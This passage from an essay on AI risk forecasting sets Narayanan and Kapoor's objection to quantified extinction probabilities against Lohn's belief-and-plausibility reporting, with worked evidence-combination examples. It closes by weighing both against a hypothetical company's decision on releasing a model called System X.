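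### The objection that no method stands behind the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reporting format can justify a probability of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: by using past frequencies, as a car insurer does; by calculating it from an exact understanding of how the event comes about; or by pointing to a good record on similar questions. AI extinction has no past cases, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution reveal little about whether people could control a superintelligent system. Nobody has a reliable model of how AI extinction would happen either. And a good record on other subjects doesn't carry over: Narayanan and Kapoor would not believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

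They see no reason why averaging should help, since the forecasters may share a bias. They suspect an upward bias, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Readers also tend to assume that a panel's average comes from data, because most published risk figures do. In the preface to their 2026 repost, they stress that the problem is specific to existential risk from AI and that quantifying forecasts is generally good.

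They make a separate political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that "the experts' average was 6%" doesn't explain anything. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that only question researchers and publish the aggregate.

### Reporting belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a different remedy in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. The "belief" in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6, because one side definitely has a star. The "plausibility" is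 4/6, because four sides could have one.

Experts can describe a risk in the same way, by dividing 100% between evidence for the harm, evidence against it and ignorance. Belief is the first part, and plausibility is the first part plus ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for the harm by all the evidence, for and against. Two experts who both answer 10% might then mean very different things:

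| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 90% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert B | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% | 1% | 91% |

A company might reasonably respond to A by deciding now and to B by paying for more tests. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence for the harm is and how strong the evidence against it is.

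Combining these answers is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each expert's remaining weight is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% (1 − 0.85 × 0.80) and the plausibility is 100%. If the remaining weight is evidence against a catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, agree on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, and conflict over the other 29%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights to total 100%, so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

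These rules treat the experts as independent sources of evidence, which can produce absurd results for rare harms. If organisers assumed no ignorance and applied Dempster's rule to the System X panel's five answers, the combined belief would be about 1 in 130 million. Each low answer would count as separate evidence against the harm, even if all the experts had started from the same low base rate. Lohn describes another method for experts who share evidence, and acknowledges that the variety of methods, with their varied and sometimes strange results, is an important shortcoming. He wants to improve how people think and talk about risk, and does not claim that belief and plausibility are more accurate. A panel can get most of that benefit by publishing each expert's belief and plausibility beside their probability, without combining them.

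### Replies, and which uses the objection reaches

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. A company that won't spend $30 million to prevent a $1 billion loss is acting as if the risk is below 3%. Karger and colleagues similarly argue that making institutions robust to every shock is too expensive to do everywhere, so someone has to set priorities, which requires estimating probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* applies the argument to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much.

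The reply shows that a company has to judge whether the risk is above or below 3%, but not that anyone can judge this well or that a figure as precise as 10.5% is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help across a wide range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. Where such policies exist, governments don't need an exact figure, but a company deciding whether to release System X has to say yes or no.

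The other reply is that people can check numbers but not vague words. The Metaculus employee points to a question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary was contradictory. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a single success, picked afterwards, on a question that resolved within months. It is much stronger evidence for a panel's answers to near-term questions than for its estimate of extinction.

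Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy, and say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. The objection is strongest when a government cites an average probability of extinction as grounds for banning or restricting AI models. It is weaker for the System X question, which covers one year and a kind of crime with a long record, although nobody has a record of what this system would add. It barely applies to forecasts of benchmark scores or ransomware losses, or to a panel that a company uses to decide which risks to study first.

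A company's release decision isn't purely private, though, because the people an attack would hurt have no part in it. If the company holds System X back because of an unvalidated 10.5%, most of the loss is its own. But a company that releases the system and cites an unvalidated 2% to reassure the public is asking other people to accept a risk based on that number, and it owes them the same justification that Narayanan and Kapoor demand of governments.
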